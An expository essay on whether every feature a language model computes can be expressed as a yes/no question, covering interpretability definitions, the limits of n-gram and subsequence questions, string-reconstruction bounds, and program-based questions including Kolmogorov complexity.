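# Can every feature of a text be captured by yes/no questions if the questions may be as specific as we like?

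## The argument and the three things "askable" can mean

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs are good. Because no person chooses the weights, nobody knows at the outset what they do. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make its prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Much interpretability research consists of picking one of these activations, finding out which texts make it large, and describing what it responds to, such as years or words of praise.

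A description of this kind amounts to a yes/no question. If someone says a number responds to years, they are predicting that it will be large on texts where the answer to "Does this text mention a year?" is yes, and small on the others. According to a short argument, every such number has a question that fits it if the questions may be as specific as we like, and the only real limit applies to short questions that mean something to a person. Most of this argument is a proof, but how much a fit is worth when any question is allowed is a separate issue.

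### Features and questions as functions

A feature here is a function that a model computes from a text. For example, the activation of a single neuron (one of the small units that make up a network) is a number that depends on the text. A threshold turns that number into a yes or a no.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "cat", "dog" and "red", and every text is exactly two words long, so there are nine possible texts. Suppose also that one unit exceeds 0.3 on "red cat", "red dog", "red red", "cat red" and "dog red", and stays below 0.3 on the other four. The answer to "Does the text contain 'red'?" is yes for the same five texts and no for the other four, so the unit and the question are identical as functions from texts to yes or no. Now suppose another unit exceeds 0.3 only on "red cat", "cat cat" and "dog red". No simple question obviously matches this unit, but "Is the text 'red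 cat', 'cat cat' or 'dog red'?" matches it exactly.

Researchers already use definitions much like these. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a neuron as a function from inputs to real numbers and a concept as a function from the same inputs to a value between 0 and 1. They explain the neuron by searching a stated set of concepts for the one most similar to it. Their inputs are images, but the definitions also apply to other kinds of input. For text, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings and test whether the neuron's activation is above zero on exactly those strings.

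Whether an answer is yes or no depends partly on the threshold. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a yes, while Yan and colleagues, in their simulations, count only the top 5%. A threshold discards information, but more yes/no functions can always recover it. A sixteen-bit number, for example, can be represented by sixteen of them, one per bit. Interpreting the question is a harder problem, because an English question is not a function until somebody settles how to answer it. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 (they included both), and they remark that explanations often need their own explanations.

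The word "feature" has other uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several, including single neurons and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, uses the word for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. That usage settles by definition whether every feature has a question that people understand. To avoid this, a feature here is any function the model computes, whether or not anyone can make sense of it. The survey allows that a network may use concepts with no natural human description.

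A token is the unit into which a model splits text, usually a word or part of a word, and an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. In an opaque embedding, a neural network produces the numbers, which have no stated meaning. In a question-based embedding, each number is the answer to one fixed yes/no question. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) builds such embeddings by asking a language model questions like "Does the input mention time?"

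A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its first half turns the activations at one place in the model into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each nonzero number by its dictionary entry and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. In the standard version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero. Researchers train SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and they hope that dictionary entries do so less often. How strongly an entry is active depends on the text, so each entry is a feature in the sense used here.

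### The argument in steps

1. A length limit leaves a finite number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 texts of exactly ten tokens, which is enormous but finite.
2. For each text there is a question with the answer yes on that text and no on every other: "Is this text, token for token, the following one?"
3. The list of texts on which a yes/no function returns yes fixes the function completely. Two functions with the same list are the same function.
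4. Take any feature, write out its list, and join the corresponding questions with "or". The result is a single yes/no question that agrees with the feature on every text.
5. So every feature is phrasable: some question has the same answer as the feature on every text considered, however long that question is.
6. Any limit on what questions can capture must therefore concern short questions that are meaningful to a person.

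Parts of this argument have been published in work on other questions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) contains the central step, that any finite function a system computes using representations could also be computed by a look-up table, which lists the output for each input. The paper discusses this in considering whether language models represent anything at all or have merely memorised a great deal. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, makes the same point using learning theory. Zhao calls a set of strings expressible within a class of functions if some function in the class sorts every string correctly into members and non-members. If the class is unrestricted, every set is expressible, and the notion becomes what Zhao calls "vacuous".

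The argument shows that every feature is phrasable, given three assumptions. The first is that text length is limited, as it is in real models. Without a limit, a feature's list could be infinite, and there are more yes/no functions on an infinite set of texts than there are finite questions. The second is that the feature depends only on the text, which is true of an activation if the computation has no random element. The third and most important is that the question language, meaning the set of questions one is allowed to ask, includes a question for each exact text and permits "or" any number of times. Many natural question languages don't meet this requirement. If the only questions are "Does this token appear?", then "red cat" and "cat red" receive the same answers, and no combination of those answers can match a unit that is active on one and not on the other.

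The proof also doesn't help us find the question. Writing out the list requires the feature's value on all 10^47 texts, and those values can come only from the network.

The last step is a diagnosis of where the difficulty must lie if the earlier steps are granted, and people who build explanation methods have tended to agree with it. In 2023 OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* described a method that produces short English explanations of neurons. Among its limitations, the researchers noted that some neurons may have behaviour "impossible to describe succinctly", and that others may represent concepts for which humans have no words. "Succinctly" is the right qualification, because a description of some length always exists. But the last step assumes that shortness and meaning go together, and it leaves open who is supposed to answer the question.

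### Phrasable, answerable, human-meaningful

Calling a feature "askable" can mean any of three things. The feature may be phrasable, in the sense just given, relative to some question language. The question may be answerable, which means that a named answerer (a person, a language model, a program) can answer it correctly from the text alone. Or the question may be human-meaningful, which means that a person can not only read it but also understand it, apply it to new texts and use it in reasoning.

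Each of these can hold without the others. For example, a question could be whether the present text is one of a million texts listed in the question itself. A simple program can answer it in a fraction of a second without error. But a person who read the whole list could say nothing about a text outside it except that it is not on the list. The feature is phrasable and the program can answer the question, but the question is almost useless as an aid to thought.

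The reverse case is more familiar. A schoolchild can understand the question "Is the number in this text prime?" The question means the same thing when the number has three hundred digits, but then no person can answer it unaided, while a computer can do so at once.

Benara and colleagues found an example of this with language models as the answerers. They tested several models on 54 collections of texts, each paired with a yes/no question, and found fairly high accuracy on average. The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?", scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts that should have received a no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and mathematical notation, so the models answered yes to most of them. Those were 2024 models, and today's would probably do better, which would make the question answerable without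 any change to its wording. A weak answerer can also make an embedding wrong about the texts even when the questions behind it are perfectly clear.

Zhao makes a related distinction between expressibility and computability, and gives the extreme case. A function that correctly sorts all programs into those that eventually stop and those that run forever exists mathematically, but Alan Turing proved that no program computes it. His result depends on allowing programs of unlimited length. For any finite collection, a table of the right answers exists, though possibly nobody could compile it. An exact criterion can therefore exist even when no mechanical procedure can always apply it correctly.

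### The question that names the network's own unit

The gap between fitting a feature and explaining it shows most plainly in a question that is short:

"Does unit 4,312 of this network exceed 0.3 on this text?"

The question is eleven words long and grammatical. Its answers match the feature on every text, because it is the feature. It therefore has the highest possible fidelity, which measures how closely the answers to a question match the feature on texts not used to write the question. But it explains nothing, because nobody can answer it from the text without running the network or at least already knowing what unit 4,312 responds to, which the explanation was meant to supply. A limit on length alone would not exclude this question, so the last step of the argument needs a repair.

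Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for an internal component of a model, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. The question about unit 4,312 names the vehicle, but an explanation of the unit would have to give the content, in terms that apply to a text whether or not this network exists.

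Whole networks have the same kind of empty description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a simpler causal model that reproduces a circuit's behaviour. They observe that every circuit then has a "trivial interpretation", the circuit itself, which they call "not very useful". Their theory offers a way to measure this emptiness by how far apart the network settings that carry out an interpretation can be. If the interpretation is the circuit itself, and each part has to correspond to itself, only one setting qualifies and the spread is zero. The question about unit 4,312 has the same defect, since there is no reason to expect that unit to do anything similar if the network is trained again from a different random start. "Does this text mention a year?", by contrast, could describe units in many networks.

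The question about unit 4,312 is simple, at least if one counts words, but it gives a person nothing to reason with, so its problem is not quite a lack of compression either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that good explanations compress what they explain, but that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and normally gives nobody a better understanding of it. The second paper in their series, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), considers a complete trace of a network's computation on a given input, which it calls the straightforward explanation of the output. Such a trace exists for every network and every input, and it is accurate, precise and falsifiable. The paper still declines to call it a good explanation, because it is highly complex and treats each input on its own, without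 connecting one case to the next. The million-entry list also fails on simplicity.

A rule against questions that mention the network would not save the argument, because it excludes the eleven-word question but not the function behind it. One can replace "unit 4,312 of this network" with the relevant weights and the arithmetic that combines them, and ask whether the result exceeds 0.3. This question refers only to the text and to numbers, though for a modern model it would contain billions of numbers. The eleven-word question is shorter only because it refers to a long description stored elsewhere.

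The question can still be useful for some purposes. An engineer who can run the network may find that unit 4,312 tends to be high shortly before the model produces something harmful, and may use this measurement to trigger an alarm even if no one yet understands it.

### What a match or a failure is worth

These distinctions matter because researchers commonly report that a question captures some feature, or that no question does. Neither report is very informative until the reader knows which questions were allowed.

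For the positive report, Yan and colleagues supply the arithmetic. A researcher normally checks a question on a sample of inputs and hopes that the agreement carries over to the rest. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement on the sample is close to the true agreement for every concept in the search set at once. When agreement means the share of inputs on which the concept and the neuron coincide, the gap is at most

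√( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of sampled inputs and |C| the number of concepts in the set. With 10,000 sampled texts, 1,000 candidate questions and δ at 5%, the gap comes to about 2.3 percentage points, which is respectable. Now let the candidates be all yes/no functions on the ten-token texts. There are 2^N of these, where N is the number of texts, and to keep the gap at 2.3 points the formula demands over 600 times as many samples as there are texts. A sharper theorem would not rescue the situation. Among unrestricted questions there is always one that agrees with the feature on every text in the sample and disagrees with it on every text outside.

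A similar result holds for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, such that changing one has the corresponding effect on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Most published work avoids this by allowing only linear maps. Restricting the maps makes a match informative, just as restricting the questions makes it informative that they can capture a feature.

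The negative report has the opposite weakness, since by the argument above it is false when the question language is unrestricted. It may well be true in a restricted language, but then it concerns the restriction as much as the feature. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) considers the case where the space of candidate explanations contains no interpretable solution for a neuron. The remedies it discusses include longer explanations and more expressive logical operators, either of which would change the question language. Barez and colleagues give advice on a related problem that applies easily here. They say that a team that searches a model for a circuit responsible for deception and finds none should state which parts it examined and with what tools, rather than announce that no such circuit exists.

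There is some precedent for fixing the language in advance. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) links a model's interpretability to the ability to answer questions about it, and proposes a logical language, FOIL, for writing those questions. Huang and colleagues, after much trouble with vague phrases like "words related to", suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations. That would remove the vagueness, though perhaps make the explanations harder to read, and it would not by itself rule out the million-entry list.

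A usable negative result might be that one named language model proposed 5,000 English questions of at most twenty words, another answered them, and no question agreed with this unit on more than 80% of 10,000 fresh texts. A reader can dispute any of these numbers or repeat the search with questions of up to forty words.

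## What token and n-gram questions can and cannot express

The proof that every feature is phrasable uses a separate question for each exact text. People who describe language usually ask simpler questions, such as whether a certain word or phrase appears. Anyone can understand these questions, and a simple program can answer them without error. But the features they can express depend heavily on how long the phrases may be and whether the length of the texts is limited.

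### Single tokens

Single-token questions can't separate "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If each word is one token, the two headlines contain the same tokens, so every such question has the same answer for both, and so does every combination of these questions.

The answers to all the single-token questions determine which tokens a text contains, but not their order or how often each one occurs. "Very good" and "very very good" have the same answers, and a text of ten different tokens has the same answers as its 3,628,799 rearrangements. Many features can still be expressed, such as whether a text names a day of the week, which takes only seven questions joined with "or".

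Questions about longer runs recover some of the order. "Does 'dog bites' appear?" separates the two headlines, and questions about runs as long as the text itself recover all of it.

### One question for each text

Suppose every text under consideration has exactly n tokens. A run of n tokens then appears in a text only if it is the whole text, because there is no room for anything else. So the recipe in the proof works with n-gram questions. If s₁, s₂, …, s_m are the texts on which a feature f is yes, then, for any text x,

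f(x) = yes exactly when s₁ appears in x, or s₂ appears in x, or … or s_m appears in x.

Logicians call a chain of statements joined by "or" a disjunction.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "tick" and "tock" and n is 3, so there are eight possible texts. Let the feature be yes when "tick" is in the majority, which happens in "tick tick tick", "tick tick tock", "tick tock tick" and "tock tick tick". The recipe joins four questions with "or", one for each of these texts. If the text is "tick tick tock", the answer to one of the questions is yes, so the disjunction is true. If the text is "tock tick tock", all four answers are no, so the disjunction is false.

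A shorter question is equivalent here: "Does 'tick tick' or 'tick tock tick' appear?" But no combination of one-word and two-word questions can determine whether "tick" has the majority, because "tick tock tick" and "tock tick tock" contain the same words and the same two-word runs ("tick tock" and "tock tick"), yet "tick" has the majority only in the first. Any other two of the eight texts differ in at least one word or two-word run. Of the 2^8 = 256 yes/no features on the eight texts, exactly half have different values on "tick tock tick" and "tock tick tock". Those 128 features need a three-word question, while one-word and two-word questions are enough for the rest.

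The same problem arises at every length. "Tick tock" repeated five times and "tock tick" repeated five times are different ten-word texts, but they contain exactly the same runs of every length up to nine. So questions about whether a text contains a given run can express every feature of ten-word texts only if the runs can be ten words long.

For a real vocabulary, the list is far too long to write out. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, which again gives about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A feature that is yes on half of them has a disjunction with about 5 × 10^46 parts. Half is the worst case, because if a feature is yes on more than half of the texts, one can list the exceptions and put "not" in front. A machine that had checked a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Each further token multiplies the number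 of texts by 50,257, so the number of possible thousand-token texts has about 4,700 digits.

A long list doesn't always mean the feature needs a long question. If "red" is one token, the answer to "Does 'red' appear?" is yes for roughly 2 × 10^43 of the ten-token texts. The recipe would list every one of them, although a question naming one token is enough. The disjunction proves that a question exists, but its length is a poor guide to the length of the shortest one.

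### Texts of different lengths

The recipe fails when texts vary in length. Suppose the feature is yes on "dog bites man" and on nothing else. The run "dog bites man" also appears in "the dog bites man", so asking whether a text contains that run gives yes for both. Adding more questions with "and" or "or" can't fix this, because every run in the shorter text is also in the longer one.

The usual remedy is to put a start marker before the first token of every text and an end marker after the last, and to let runs include the markers. The five-symbol run made of the start marker, "dog", "bites", "man" and the end marker appears only in the text "dog bites man". *Adaptive Learning of Compressible Strings* (Fici, Prezza and Venturini, 2020) uses only the start marker, so that a question about what a string contains can serve as a question about how it begins.

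Using "not" offers a clumsier solution. A text is exactly "dog bites man" if it contains that run and contains no run made by adding one token at either end. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this requires 100,514 extra questions for every text on the list. Skiena and Sundaram (1995), in *Reconstructing Strings from Substrings*, use much the same idea to identify a hidden string of unknown length. They test every string of length one, then of length two, and so on, and stop at the length where exactly one string appears and nothing longer does.

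So if text length has any cap, n-gram questions can express every feature. For texts of up to N tokens, no n-gram needs more than N + 2 symbols, counting the two markers.

### When texts have no length limit

Without the cap, a question may combine any finite number of n-gram questions, with runs of any finite length. Let k be the number of symbols in the question's longest run. A run of k symbols is called a k-gram.

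Such questions can pick out exactly the sets of strings that computer scientists call locally testable languages. (A "language" here is a set of strings.) A language is locally testable if, for some fixed k, whether a string belongs to it depends only on which k-grams the string contains and on its first and last few symbols, at most k at each end. It doesn't matter how often the k-grams occur or in what order.

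The two notions coincide. If the longest run in a question has k symbols, the set of k-grams in the marked text determines the answer to each part of the question, and so to the whole. (Only finitely many texts are too short to contain a k-gram, and one can list them.) Conversely, a finite vocabulary has finitely many k-grams, and therefore finitely many sets of k-grams. To turn a rule that depends only on a text's set of k-grams into a question, one can describe each accepted set as "these k-grams appear and those don't" and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting question is finite but may be enormous, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token runs even without the markers.

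Many useful features belong to this class. Whether a letter begins with "Dear" is a question about a single marked run. Whether a text contains "New York" but never "New York Times" can be expressed with two runs and a "not". "Is every 'New' followed by 'York'?" seems to be about the whole text, but it also belongs because we can list the runs that must not appear, which are "New" followed by any other token or by the end marker.

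Here "not" can no longer replace the markers. If a^k means k copies of the token a in a row, the texts a^k b^k a^k and b^k a^k b^k contain exactly the same unmarked runs of up to k tokens, but only the first begins with a. So without markers, no question of this kind can express whether a text begins with a.

Some very simple features lie outside the class even with markers. One is "a appears exactly once". Suppose somebody offers a question that expresses it, and let k be the length of its longest run. Compare the texts

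b^k a b^k and b^k a b^k a b^k.

In the longer text, k copies of b separate the two a's, so a run containing both would need k + 2 symbols. Any run of k symbols therefore contains at most one a and otherwise only b's, so it also appears in the shorter text. The two texts also share their first k and last k tokens. For k = 2, the texts are bbabb and bbabbabb, and the marked runs of length 2 in both are start-b, bb, ba, ab and b-end. The proposed question therefore has the same answer on both texts, although a appears once in the shorter text and twice in the longer one. Since k could be any number, no question of this kind works.

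Any passage of at least k tokens that doesn't contain a can replace b^k as the filler. For example, if a text consists of a paragraph, a line of asterisks and the same paragraph again, adding the asterisks and the paragraph once more creates no new short runs.

Order fails in a similar way. Consider the feature "a comes before c", and compare

b^k a b^k c b^k with b^k c b^k a b^k.

No run of k symbols is long enough to contain both a and c, and each is surrounded only by b's. Swapping them therefore leaves the set of k-grams unchanged, though a comes first in one text and c in the other. The same problem arose with "dog bites man". Bigrams captured the order there because the words were neighbours, but for any fixed k, the words can be placed so far apart that k-grams fail to capture it.

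The same effect can occur in ordinary English. If we swap "dog" and "cat" in "we saw the dog and then we saw the cat and then we left", the new sentence has the same runs of up to four symbols as the original, markers included. To find out which animal came first, we have to ask about a run of at least five symbols, such as the start marker followed by "we saw the dog".

If text length is capped, n-gram questions can express these features again, but only if the runs can grow with the cap. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the pair of texts used against "exactly one a" fits for every k up to 332, so runs of 332 tokens are still too short. N-gram rules extracted from a real model may still predict it well on everyday text, where long stretches of identical filler are rare.

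### Questions that allow gaps

Both counterexamples depend on the tokens in a question having to be adjacent. A subsequence of a text keeps the order of the tokens but may skip some of them, so "dog man" is a subsequence of "dog bites man". Yes/no questions about subsequences can capture both features. A text contains a exactly once when "a" is a subsequence and "a a" is not. In texts that contain one a and one c, a comes before c exactly when "a c" is a subsequence. Neither feature requires a subsequence of more than two tokens, however long the text.

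But subsequence questions, unlike n-gram questions, cannot always detect whether one word directly follows another. Let one text be "New York and" repeated k times, and another "New and York" repeated k times. In both texts, every block of three words contains "New", "York" and "and". Any sequence of up to k of these words is therefore a subsequence of both texts, because each word can be picked from a different block. So every subsequence question with up to k tokens has the same answer on both texts, even though "York" directly follows "New" only in the first. Since this works for every k, subsequence questions with a fixed maximum length cannot determine whether "New York" appears if texts can be any length.

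Neither language contains the other, so calling one of them "more specific" would be misleading. Even both kinds of question together would not express whether a text has an even number of tokens, which a very short program can compute.

### How many questions identify a text

So far each feature has had its own question. One can also ask how many questions it takes to capture every feature at once. A set of questions does this exactly when its answers identify the text. If the answers identify the text, they determine the value of every feature on it. If two different texts have the same answers, some feature is yes for one and no for the other, and the answers can't determine it.

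Researchers have studied this problem for decades because of DNA sequencing. In sequencing by hybridization, a laboratory exposes an unknown strand of DNA to short known fragments and observes which ones bind. Each fragment that binds corresponds to a yes answer to "Is this string a substring of the unknown one?", where a substring is an unbroken run of letters. Skiena and Sundaram proposed an adaptive strategy, meaning one that chooses each fragment based on the earlier results.

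A simple adaptive strategy can find a hidden string of n letters from an alphabet of σ letters. The questioner asks about single letters until one is present, then tries each letter of the alphabet after it until a two-letter run is present, and continues to the right in this way. When no letter extends the run, it has reached the end of the string, and the questioner extends it to the left instead. Each letter takes at most σ questions, and Skiena and Sundaram count at most σ(n + 1) in total. A refinement reduces this to (σ − 1)n plus smaller terms. For ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the simple version needs at most 552,827 questions, compared with about 10^47 for testing every possible text.

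Half a million questions is still a lot for ten tokens. In the worst case, a yes/no answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so any strategy needs at least n log₂ σ questions, which is 157 here. The substring strategy needs so many more because the answer to a question about one particular token is nearly always no, which rules out only a small fraction of the candidates.

Skiena and Sundaram prove that for long strings over a large alphabet, no cleverer choice of substrings avoids this waste. They imagine a game between a questioner and an answerer. The answerer need not choose a string in advance, but some string must always fit all the answers given so far. The answerer reveals that the string is a de Bruijn sequence, a circular string in which every possible run of m letters occurs exactly once. Questions about runs of up to m letters are then useless, because the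 answer is always yes. For longer runs, the answerer says no whenever the questioner has not yet established every part of the run. The questioner then needs at least about σn/4 questions, which is within a factor of four of the best known strategy. The bound holds even if each answer also gives the number of times the run occurs.

*Reconstructing Strings from Substrings* (Iwama, Teruyama and Tsuyama, 2018) gives a strategy for finding a hidden string of known length n over a two-letter alphabet. It needs at most n + 6 questions on average, close to the n that are necessary. For a string of 100 letters, that is at most 106 questions on average.

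Subsequence questions are much more efficient for large alphabets. Skiena and Sundaram first find how many times each letter occurs. "Is aaaa a subsequence?" amounts to asking whether there are at least four a's, so a binary search gives the number. They then merge the letters into longer and longer subsequences, using more searches to find how the pieces interleave. *Adaptive Exact Learning in a Mixed-Up World* (Afshar, Amir and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of questions to σ⌈log₂ n⌉ + n⌈log₂ σ⌉ when n is known, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a text of 1,000 GPT-2 tokens, this is about 519,000 questions, against some 50 million for the simple substring strategy, because σ and n are no longer multiplied together.

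A text that is not arbitrary also takes fewer questions to identify. Fici and colleagues show that for a string of known length over a two-letter alphabet, the number of questions need only be proportional to the string's size after compression, whatever compression program one chooses. Their strategy lists all the strings that compress at least as well as the hidden one, then repeatedly asks about a substring that between a fifth and four fifths of the remaining candidates contain. Skiena and Sundaram had proved that such a substring always exists. Compiling the list, however, takes exponential time. Fici and colleagues also prove the converse, that any adaptive strategy yields a compression method. The answers can be stored as ones and zeros, and anyone who knows the strategy can use them to recover the string. A list of answers that identifies a text is thus an encoding of the text, so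 it can't be shorter on average than the best encoding.

### Questions fixed in advance

All of these strategies use earlier answers to choose the next question. Far more questions are needed if the whole list must be fixed in advance. Fici and colleagues credit *Reconstructing strings from substrings in rounds* (Margaritis and Skiena, 1995) with the result that a fixed list needs about σ^(k/2)/k questions to reveal all the substrings of length k, where σ is the size of the alphabet. For two letters and k = 100, that is over 10^13 questions, while an adaptive strategy would identify a whole string of 100 letters with about 106. For substrings of ten GPT-2 tokens, a fixed list would need about 3 × 10^22 questions.

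The reason for the exponential is easiest to see when the hidden text is itself k tokens long. Suppose one text is a passage w of k/2 tokens written twice in a row, and another is w with its first token moved to the end, also written twice. "Tick tock tick tock" and "tock tick tock tick" are an example. Both texts repeat the same cycle, and both contain every run of up to k/2 + 1 tokens that the cycle allows. Only a question about a longer run can distinguish them, but a run that long contains the entire cycle, so the same question can't distinguish two texts built on a different cycle. Each cycle therefore needs its own question, except cycles of one repeated token, for which the two texts are identical. There are σ^(k/2) passages of k/2 tokens, and at most k/2 of them share a cycle, so there are roughly 2σ^(k/2)/k cycles.

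A start marker would make these particular pairs easy to separate, but the number of questions needed would still grow exponentially with the length of the text. Choose any passage w of m tokens that contains neither a nor c, and compare "w a w c w" with "w c w a w", which are the texts from the counterexample about order with w as the filler. Any run that appears in only one of them must contain a complete copy of w with a, c or a marker on each side, so it can separate the pair for only one w. There are (σ − 2)^m such passages, so a fixed list needs at least that many questions to separate every pair. For texts of eleven GPT-2 tokens, where m is 3, this is more than 10^14.

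Adaptive strategies avoid this problem because they skip most of the possible questions. After learning that "dog" appears, a questioner can try "dog bites" and "dog barks" without asking about "cat barks". A fixed list has to include every question that might be needed for some text.

These are worst cases, and most strings are easier to identify. Tsur (2005), in *Tight bounds for string reconstruction using substring queries*, shows that for a fixed alphabet it takes on the order of n²/√ε questions to identify all but a fraction ε of the strings of length n. Identifying 99% of them (ε = 0.01) therefore takes on the order of 10n² questions, which is large but not exponential. However, the result concerns typical strings among all possible ones, which look like random sequences of letters and rarely contain long repeated passages.

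Repetition causes this ambiguity. Fici and colleagues cite the result that if the longest repeated run in a string has r letters, the set of all its runs of r + 2 letters determines the string. In the sentence about the dog and the cat, the longest repeated runs are the three-word runs "we saw the" and "and then we", so its five-word runs identify it. Its four-word runs don't, as the swapped sentence shows. English is full of stock phrases, and legal or technical documents often repeat whole paragraphs, so results about random strings may be too optimistic for real text.

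DNA laboratories have used fixed lists of fragments. A classical sequencing chip tests for all 65,536 possible eight-letter fragments at once. Skiena and Sundaram report that even without measurement errors it identifies strands of 200 letters in only 94 of 100 cases. They illustrate the problem with the strings atcgatgac and atgatcgac, which contain the same seven three-letter fragments. A chip that tests for every three-letter fragment would therefore give identical results for both.

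Between the two extremes, one can ask questions in batches and choose each batch after seeing the answers to the previous ones. In *Sequencing by Hybridization in few rounds*, Tsur shows that almost all strings of length n can be recovered with log* n batches, each of a size proportional to n. Here log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1, which is no more than 5 for any length that could arise in practice. A few rounds are therefore enough to avoid many of the extra questions needed when all of them are fixed in advance, at least for typical strings.

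### Why an embedding is the fixed case

A question-based embedding uses the same list of questions for every text, so no question depends on earlier answers. If the seventeenth question were about time for one text and about animals for another, the two answers could not be sensibly compared or given a common weight in a prediction. The lower bounds for fixed lists therefore apply to any embedding whose questions are about the presence of n-grams and whose answers must determine every feature of every text. An embedding that only has to capture one feature, or separate the texts in one collection, may need far fewer questions.

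The number of questions grows exponentially only when the list is fixed and the questions are restricted to n-grams. Tsur's 2005 paper shows that if a question may ask whether any string from a given set appears, a number of questions proportional to n is enough for nearly all strings. Questions about position do better still. We can number the 50,257 tokens in binary, using sixteen digits for each, and then ask of each digit in each of the ten positions, "Is this digit of the token's number a 1?" These 160 questions are the same for every text, and their answers identify every ten-token text, with only three more questions than the minimum of 157.

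In the language of n-grams, each of those 160 questions could be written as a disjunction of whole texts, many with around 5 × 10^46 parts. Shortening the list of questions has made the questions themselves longer. A program can answer them instantly, but they mean almost nothing to a person because the numbering of the tokens is arbitrary. The 160 answers determine everything about a text, including whether it mentions time, but a person would have to decode the text from the digits and read it to find out.

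## Questions written as programs

No n-gram or subsequence question can determine whether a text of any length has an even number of tokens, but a program can do it by counting. We can therefore allow any question of the form "Does program P return yes on this text?", where P can be any program. These questions include all the n-gram and subsequence questions, because programs can search for runs and subsequences. They also cover counts, order and arithmetic, such as whether "dog" occurs more often than "cat", whether "dog" comes first however far apart the words are, or whether the figures in an invoice add up. One program can handle texts of every length, whereas n-grams had to become longer as the texts did.

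A program can recognise the members of any finite set by storing them all and checking against the list, as Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. A question that lists exact texts joined by "or" can therefore be written as a program, so every question that could be phrased before still can be.

### Functions that no program computes

If texts can be any length, some yes/no functions have no program. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, ordered by length and then alphabetically. We can list all texts in the same way, as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. We can then define a function that returns yes on text tᵢ exactly when program Pᵢ does not return yes on it. This function differs from each program Pᵢ on text tᵢ, so no program computes it.

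Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members fit into a single list. There are countably many programs but uncountably many yes/no functions on an infinite set of texts, so nearly all of these functions have no program that computes them. The same limit applies to questions written in English, since each is also a finite string of symbols.

However, none of the missing functions is a feature of a model that runs on a computer. The model's weights and the instructions for using them form a program for each feature, so programs can express every feature of such a model, even without a limit on text length. This guarantees very little, because the program may be the network itself, and the question then amounts to the one about unit 4,312.

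For some questions in this language, no program can always give the right answer. Suppose P runs the text as a program and returns yes if it stops. If the text runs forever, so does P, and by Turing's result no other program can answer correctly every time either. Rice's theorem, a related result that Bédard covers, implies that no general procedure can tell whether two programs compute the same function. If text length is capped and both programs always stop, one could compare them on every text, but with a cap of ten tokens that means running each program 10^47 times.

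### Parity

Suppose a text has n positions, some of which carry a mark, and the feature is yes when the number of marked positions is even. If the marks are a list of ones and zeros, the question takes one line of Python:

`sum(marks) % 2 == 0`

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, here by 2. The same line works for twenty positions or twenty million.

Whether the number of marks is even can also be asked as a list of alternatives joined with "or", where each alternative specifies which positions have marks and which don't. For three positions there are four alternatives: no marks, marks on just the first and second, just the first and third, or just the second and third. Every alternative has to specify every position. If it left one open, it would still apply when a mark added or removed there made the number odd. So each alternative covers exactly one arrangement of marks.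 Half of the 2^n arrangements of n positions have an even number, so the list needs 2^(n−1) alternatives, which is 524,288 for n = 20. Listing the exceptions wouldn't be shorter, because equally many arrangements have an odd number.

The same words "and", "or" and "not" give a much shorter formula if we may nest them. We can split the positions into two halves and use the fact that the total is even when both halves are even or neither is. Doing the same within each half, down to single positions, gives a formula that mentions positions 448 times when n is 20, while the list of alternatives mentions them over ten million times. A claim that a feature needs a description of a certain length is therefore incomplete until we know the question language, including how its parts may combine.

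### The shortest program

One might hope to remove this dependence by allowing all programs and looking for the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops:

C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here U is the programming language, p is a program and |p| is its length. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π. All ten digits occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies needs over 33 billion bits, but a program that computes them from a formula for π needs only a few lines.

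We can represent a feature as a string by putting the texts in a fixed order and writing 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. This string is a lookup table, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For parity on twenty positions, the table has 1,048,576 bits, but a Python program of about sixty characters, or about 500 bits, can print it.

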